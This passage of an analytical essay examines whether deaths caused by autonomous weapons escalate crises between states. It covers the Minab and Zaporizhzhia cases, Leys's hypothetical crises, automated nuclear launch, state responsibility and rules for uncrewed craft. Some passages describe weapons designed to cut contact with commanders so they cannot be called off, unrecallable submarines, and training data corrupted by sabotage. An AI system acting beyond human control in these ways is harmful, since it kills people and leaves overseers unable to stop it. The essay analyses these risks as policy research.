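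In response to the school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the company that built Maven, made dozens of changes to the software so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Maven still can't correct the military's main databases, and Iran has no way to check that the changes work.

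### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. This case is closer than Minab to a machine killing through its own error. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, forensic analysis indicated that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. People had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near people who were sheltering.

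The evidence that no one was flying it is better than in most earlier cases, where analysts had to rely on the account of a manufacturer or a witness. But the phrase "chose its own target" could mislead, because its operators had selected the kind of object to attack and the software had to find one and fly there. The three people who died were not the intended target. They died because it flew badly and clipped a roof, as a tired human pilot might have done.

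The deaths also differ from those in an earlier case that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes. About two years before, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, as the people who launched the drones intended.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and argues that current law has no good answer, since the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim. That may be a serious problem for a prosecutor, but it mattered much less to Ukraine, which had been fighting off a Russian invasion for more than four years. Castellanos-Jankiewicz records no Ukrainian attempt to divide the blame between the drone's operators and its software, and Ukraine had little reason to make one. Russia had sent an explosive drone to blow up fuel tanks in a city. Even if the crash was a malfunction, the attack was deliberate, and a government can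 hold the attacker responsible for whatever the weapon hits.

Nobody wanted an attack in the patrol-vessel story, whereas the Zaporizhzhia attack was intended and only its victims were not. Ukrainians could therefore be just as angry about a crash caused by a human pilot as about one caused by a program. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article in favour of a treaty on such weapons also doesn't link any particular Ukrainian reprisal to the three deaths, and one would be hard to recognise because both countries launch attacks constantly.

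### Allies, enemies and too few cases

Advanced American air-defence systems were involved in both the Tornado and the Iran Air shootdowns. Patriot's software misclassified the British jet, and Britain accepted that the shootdown was an accident. Aegis tracked the Iranian airliner correctly but its crew misread the data, and Iran never accepted that the shootdown was an accident. The two governments may have reacted differently because Britain was fighting beside the United States and Iran was fighting against it, rather than because governments forgive machines more readily than people.

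Sorting incidents by just four yes-or-no questions gives 16 combinations, more than the ten incidents here, counting Belgrade: whether the two states were friendly, whether the responsible state apologised promptly, whether they were already at war, and whether a machine made the error. Minab and Zaporizhzhia nearly match on the first three, but about fifty times as many people died at Minab, and software had some part in both.

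The responses vary too little to help much in comparing deaths caused by machines with deaths caused by people. Apart from the two cases in open wars, no injured state is known to have attacked the state responsible in response to the error. The injured states chose protests, sanctions, lawsuits and stronger defences. If a machine's error made retaliation somewhat more likely or slightly more severe, ten cases like these would not reveal it. The list is also skewed towards famous incidents. It may omit others that governments settled quietly, or that the responsible state concealed with the injured state's agreement.

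The timing of the explanations is more informative. India first blamed a malfunction and took five months to attribute the incident to human error instead. The first detailed reports of Maven's role at Minab came nearly seven months after the strike. Pakistan had only minutes or hours to decide whether to fire back, and Iran was at war by the end of the morning. A government in that position doesn't yet know whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The same software fault could therefore worsen a crisis if people suspect it at once, but have no effect if it comes to light after the shooting has stopped.

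## Crisis-stability analyses and what they imply for military AI

Analysts have little history to draw on when they ask whether autonomous weapons would make war between states more likely, so they reason from imagined crises, wargames and what they know about how armed forces behave. Most of their reasons for concern would hold even if governments treated a machine's error the same way they treat a person's.

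### Five imagined crises

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes five crises involving the United States. Only the first depends mainly on how governments react to a machine's error, and there the machine's involvement gives them a reason for restraint.

In a hypothetical scenario from Leys, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians through Turkey's airspace. Russia says it doesn't know why the battery fired but suspects a fault in the autonomous targeting system. Nobody can check this, and Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. Leys thinks the possible malfunction would give Washington a respectable reason not to fight. Washington could instead call for international inspections of the system, or for Russia to pull back its batteries. Leys writes that "if there is no one to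 blame, there is no one to bomb," but accepts that leaders may blame the weapon's owner anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

But the US government is looking for a way out of a crisis in which the people killed were Turkish. An ally that lost no one can accept an excuse that the government whose people died finds insulting. The US experts who were less forgiving of a rival's AI accident were judging the deaths of US troops, so their answers don't contradict Leys. If both are right, a malfunction could split an alliance, with one member demanding retaliation while the others blame faulty software.

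The second crisis takes place over the South China Sea, where an American fighter is flying with four autonomous escorts. A Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the escorts rams it to protect the pilot. Leys expects both governments to react less strongly than they would to a pilot's death, and compares two incidents from 2016. Americans were outraged when Iran detained ten US sailors that January, but reacted mildly when China seized an American underwater drone in December.

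In the third crisis, armed robots replace American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea. Like the American troops in Cold War Berlin, the soldiers had made it credible that the United States would fight, because an attack would have killed Americans. Robots can't die, so replacing the soldiers weakens that credibility. One remedy would be to program the robots to strike if a large North Korean force crossed the border, and to cut off contact with American commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them off. A glitch or a large military exercise might then start a war. In the fourth crisis, which involves no error, a president is more willing to threaten a dictatorship with air strikes because autonomous aircraft can slip past its air defences without risking a crew.

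In the fifth and darkest scenario, an autonomous American aircraft identifies a Chinese radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that might have explained it, and each government accuses the other of starting the war. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but an uncrewed American submarine that is out of radio contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans admit they can't call off their submarines, and China ends the talks.

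| Crisis | What affects the danger | Would it change if governments treated machine and human errors alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish jet | A malfunction gives an ally an excuse not to fight | Yes, because an officer's mistake would serve equally well |
| Rammed drone | Nobody dies, but both sides send more patrols | No |
| Korean border | Robots make a promise to fight less believable | No |
| Threatened air strikes | Intervening costs fewer lives | No |
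| South China Sea war | Nobody can explain the first shot or stop the submarines | Very little |

In the last case, China could leave the talks even if it had no special dislike of machines. A crewed submarine that hadn't heard about the ceasefire might also have sunk the cruiser. The problem for the Americans is that they can't promise the killing will stop, and Leys, following Schelling, points out that threats work only when they come with believable assurances.

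### Speed and caution

Horowitz discusses the dangers of speed in *When Speed Kills* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can decide what to do. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may worry that it won't have time to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It may therefore plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, or give local commanders permission in advance to use them. Both policies make an accidental nuclear war more likely, whether a person or a machine makes the first mistake.

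A wargame by the research organisation RAND supports the concern about speed. Autonomous systems in the game acted so quickly that the crisis escalated without the players intending it (*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, 2020).

Speed also leaves less time to find out whether an officer or software fired, so the sailors' government would have to guess from what it already believed about the rival's weapons.

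Horowitz also makes a case that AI won't undermine strategic stability, a term close in meaning to crisis stability. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In the United States, a major obstacle to using AI in critical systems has been the difficulty of testing it fully. AI could even slow a crisis down, since software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

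To reconcile the two arguments, Horowitz suggests that trust in a new technology goes through three stages. People first trust it too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. After disappointments and accidents, they trust it less than it deserves, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading guns to better rifles that were available. Eventually, experience brings their trust into line with the technology's performance. The greatest danger comes when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that isn't yet reliable.

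Some states may accept that danger more readily than others. Horowitz expects a nuclear power to take fewer risks with AI if it is confident that its weapons would survive a first strike. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. Autocrats who don't trust their soldiers to obey might also be tempted. Horowitz offers these as theoretical predictions, because armed forces have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems.

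The model is about a military's trust in its own machines, but a government's trust in its rival's machines affects whether it believes a malfunction occurred. The two governments may be at different stages, so an owner who honestly thinks the software is safe may face a neighbour who never thought so.

### One incident and many

Leys concluded from the rammed drone that autonomous patrols may make crises "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that is an improvement depends on the expected number of escalations, which is the number of incidents multiplied by the probability that each one escalates.

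Suppose, with invented numbers, that crewed patrols in a disputed sea lead to 10 incidents a year and that 4% of them escalate. That gives 0.4 expected escalations a year. The navy then switches to uncrewed patrols. Only 2% of incidents now escalate, but commanders send the vessels out more often and closer to the rival, so there are 30 incidents a year. Expected escalations rise to 0.6 a year, even though each incident is half as likely to escalate.

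Now suppose that some of the 30 incidents are machine errors that kill people, and that 6% of those escalate.

| Patrols | Expected escalations a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 crewed incidents | 0.40 | 34% |
| 30 uncrewed incidents, none deadly | 0.60 | 45% |
| 30 uncrewed incidents, 1 deadly | 0.64 | 48% |
| 30 uncrewed incidents, 5 deadly | 0.80 | 56% |
| 30 uncrewed incidents, 10 deadly | 1.00 | 64% |

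Five deadly errors, or one in every six incidents, are enough to make the figure for uncrewed patrols twice that for crewed patrols. Even fewer errors make a difference if the navy shows more restraint. With 20 uncrewed incidents and no deaths, the two kinds of patrol are equally dangerous, and a single deadly error makes uncrewed patrols more dangerous.

Harsher reactions to machines would explain only part of that increase, because deaths caused by people also lead to escalation. If 5% of deadly human errors escalated, the total would have reached 0.75 even if people had caused the five deadly incidents. Harsher reactions would then account for only 0.05 of the 0.80, or for 0.15 if the figure for human errors were 3%. Nobody has measured any of these rates, but in both cases the navy could reduce the danger more by halving its patrols than by persuading its neighbour to react no more harshly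 to software errors than to officers' errors.

The chances in the last column are calculated as if incidents don't affect each other, but they probably do. A government that tolerates the first rammed drone may lose patience by the tenth, or the two navies may learn to recognise each other's habits. The calculation also counts every escalation equally, whether it ends in a show of force or a war.

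CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) acknowledges that few major wars have begun with a close encounter between ships or aircraft, but gives several reasons to fear such an encounter between the United States and China. The two countries would probably disagree about whose waters or airspace it happened in. China has often refused to use military communication links when relations are bad, which is when they would be most useful. In a naval battle fought with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, so each side would feel pressure to shoot before it understood what had happened. These pressures would be just as strong after an officer's mistake as after a machine's.

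### Threats that depend on losing control

Leaders may gain something in a confrontation by giving up control, whereas the case for caution assumes that they want to keep it. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied this possibility for nuclear threats, which are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate. They compare a nuclear confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who puts a computer in charge of launching nuclear weapons does something similar, because the risk of a ruinous war won't stop the computer from launching unless someone has programmed it to take that risk into account.

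The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand. Once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia made nuclear threats with or without an automated launch system. All three experiments produced some evidence that automation made the threats more credible or people more willing to back down, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". They warn states not to build such systems, because automation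 could also make nuclear war more likely.

Automation strengthens a deterrent threat because the weapon might fire even if its owner doesn't want it to. After an accident, the owner would want to use the same fact as an excuse. If a government has told its neighbours that its patrol vessels will fire on intruders and that nobody can stop them, its claim of a malfunction is easier to believe. But it has also admitted to recklessness, since it knew the risk and hoped to use it to deter intruders.

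A state could try to avoid this by advertising its control in peacetime and loosening it in a crisis. Players in RAND's wargame changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. A real navy that did so shortly before a fatal malfunction would struggle to convince anyone that the timing was a coincidence.

The British experiments tested nuclear threats rather than accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make conventional threats more credible, but leave that question to later research.

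### What the owner can do after a machine kills

The owner of the patrol vessel can try to calm the other side by accepting responsibility, sharing data, paying compensation and withdrawing the weapon. Each of these steps addresses a different grievance, so one is a poor substitute for another.

A government can accept responsibility without admitting that it meant harm. "Our software failed, and we are responsible for using it" is a better statement than "our software failed", which sounds like an attempt to blame the machine. The government should also not give a cause until it knows one. Iran's false account of Flight 752 became a separate grievance, and India had to replace its first explanation for the missile that landed in Pakistan.

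Recorded data can help a state answer the suspicion that it is lying about a malfunction. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, suggested equipping autonomous weapons with a "black box" that would record why they acted as they did. Leys sees some merit in the idea but notes that such a report comes only after the damage, and in the imagined South China Sea war the records are lost with the machines. A navy could guard against that loss by sending copies ashore while the vessel patrols, if it has a working radio link. Even complete records may not remove the suspicion, because they can show what the software detected and did without showing why the owner set it up that way.

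Horowitz points out that openness about AI systems might also reveal a country's military capabilities or help rivals improve their weapons. The owner could let neutral inspectors examine the software and report only whether it had failed, though the sailors' government would have to trust the inspectors.

A state can pay compensation to recognise the families' loss without admitting legal fault, as the United States did after Iran Air 655. That payment took nearly eight years, too long to affect a crisis. An immediate offer would not protect other boats, but it might help more than a late one, especially if people expect larger payments when automation causes harm, as some of the research on accidents suggests.

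Only withdrawing the remaining vessels addresses the fear that they will fire too. The owner must be able to recall them, which is impossible with the submarines in Leys's last crisis, and the other side must be able to see them leave. The owner may be reluctant, because leaving disputed water can look like giving up a claim to it. Replacing the vessels with crewed ships for a few months would keep the navy present while removing the suspect software. But if the sailors' government wanted revenge more than safety, the crewed ships might only give it new targets.

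### Why the state is answerable, and where fault is disputed

International law fairly clearly makes the state responsible for its navy's weapons. Software has no legal duties towards other countries, but states do, and the law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own. Lawyers generally accept the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 as a statement of customary law. Under them, a state that breaks an international obligation is responsible for doing so. The philosophers' responsibility gap, if it exists, concerns which person deserves blame, so it doesn't release the state from responsibility.

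A state may escape responsibility if an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to obey the law. It can't use this defence if its own conduct helped cause the event or if it had accepted the risk. A government that switched on fallible software in disputed waters would find the defence hard to use, especially if it had boasted that nobody could stop its vessels.

The main disagreement is whether an honest mistake breaks the law at all. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other but lets them defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. On a strict reading, a state that fires at an imaginary attacker has broken the Charter however careful it was, but on a more lenient reading it hasn't if the mistake was honest and reasonable. The United States suggested the lenient view after shooting down Iran Air 655, and Argentina, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany,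 Italy and Japan seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively supported a narrow version that covers defensive decisions someone has to make on the spot.

That test suits an officer better than software, whose faults may have arisen during training, testing or deployment. No treaty fixes how reliable a weapon must be before its use counts as reasonable. States could demand unusually strict precautions for software that can start a fight, such as hiring friendly hackers to attack it and testing it against other autonomous systems. Governments haven't agreed that the law requires these precautions.

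Sabotage would make fault even harder to assign. If a third country had secretly corrupted the data used to train the patrol vessel's software, that country might share responsibility for the deaths or bear most of it. But the sailors' government would shift blame only if it believed the claim of sabotage, which is an even more convenient excuse than a malfunction.

If the owner did break the law, it owes reparation, and the sailors' government may be entitled to take countermeasures short of armed force, such as suspending some of its own obligations towards the owner. To shell a naval base lawfully, the government would have to show that it was defending itself and needed to use force, perhaps because other vessels with the same fault were about to fire. It couldn't lawfully shell the base as punishment, whether a machine or an officer caused the harm. Governments don't always obey this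 rule, but agreeing beforehand on what counts as reasonable care might make their reactions easier to predict.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then struck it, causing it to crash. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) points out that this behaviour would have broken the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the two countries if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Neither side had to worry much about armed drones when the agreement was signed.

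CNAS recommends extending such rules to uncrewed craft. The United States and China could amend their existing agreements on safety at sea and in the air, adopt standard signals for uncrewed vessels and aircraft, and keep armed ones out of certain areas. They could also promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, and agree on how a state would announce that it has lost control of a machine.

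Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for acting now, while the technology is mature enough for military use but states can still influence how it develops.

The loss-of-control signal bears most directly on machine errors. A warning sent before a vessel fires is much easier to believe than an excuse given afterwards. A dishonest state could send the signal and then attack on purpose, but it would risk losing the vessel, because the signal gives everyone nearby a good reason to sink it. States usually show restraint when they lose an uncrewed machine, so an honest owner might even invite its rival to sink the vessel. The signal can't help if the owner doesn't know anything is wrong,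 as when software runs without a fault but mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker.

A rule that depends on a machine's autonomy is harder to design. Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so an autonomous weapon looks much like one that a person steers from the outside. A vessel could carry a light or a radio code to show that no person was in control, but its owner could fake the signal. Horowitz therefore thinks an agreement would work best in peacetime, when states have less reason to lie and more to gain from giving notice.

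Earlier agreements have had mixed results. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near misses between the American and Soviet navies, yet Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. Agreements between India and China didn't prevent deadly border clashes beginning in 2020, but they may have limited deaths, because soldiers who had agreed to restrict their use of weapons fought with fists and clubs. CNAS doubts that new rules would have saved the American drone over the Black Sea, since a state that wants to break a rule can do so. It also warns that a state may use a broken rule to justify retaliation.

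CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested proposed rules for uncrewed craft in a tabletop game. According to Breaking Defense, the expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should follow the rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then ignored them. Predictable American machines would cause fewer accidents whatever China's machines did. But the game suggested that the rules might fail in a full-blown crisis. The rules are therefore more likely to reduce the number of incidents than the chance that a serious one escalates. That is still useful if, as in the invented example, the number of incidents is the larger part of the problem.

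### The November 2026 conference

Most governments want limits stronger than rules for encounters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement about autonomous weapons. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, held their review conference in Geneva.

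Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft treaty. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections, as Jurist reported.

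On 21 November the conference settled for the compromise of two more years of expert drafting, with no promise of a binding text. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, praised the result but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

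Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines and cluster bombs. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of binding rules, though Jurist describes them as supporting negotiations or being open to them. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave two of the main developers of these weapons free to use them as before.

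A treaty requiring human control could also change what happens after an accident. If a person had to approve each shot, fewer killings would result from software error alone, and more would resemble the cases in which an officer accepts a machine's bad advice. A state that killed foreign sailors with an outlawed weapon would look worse than one that had an accident while complying with the treaty, and its error could be harder to forgive.
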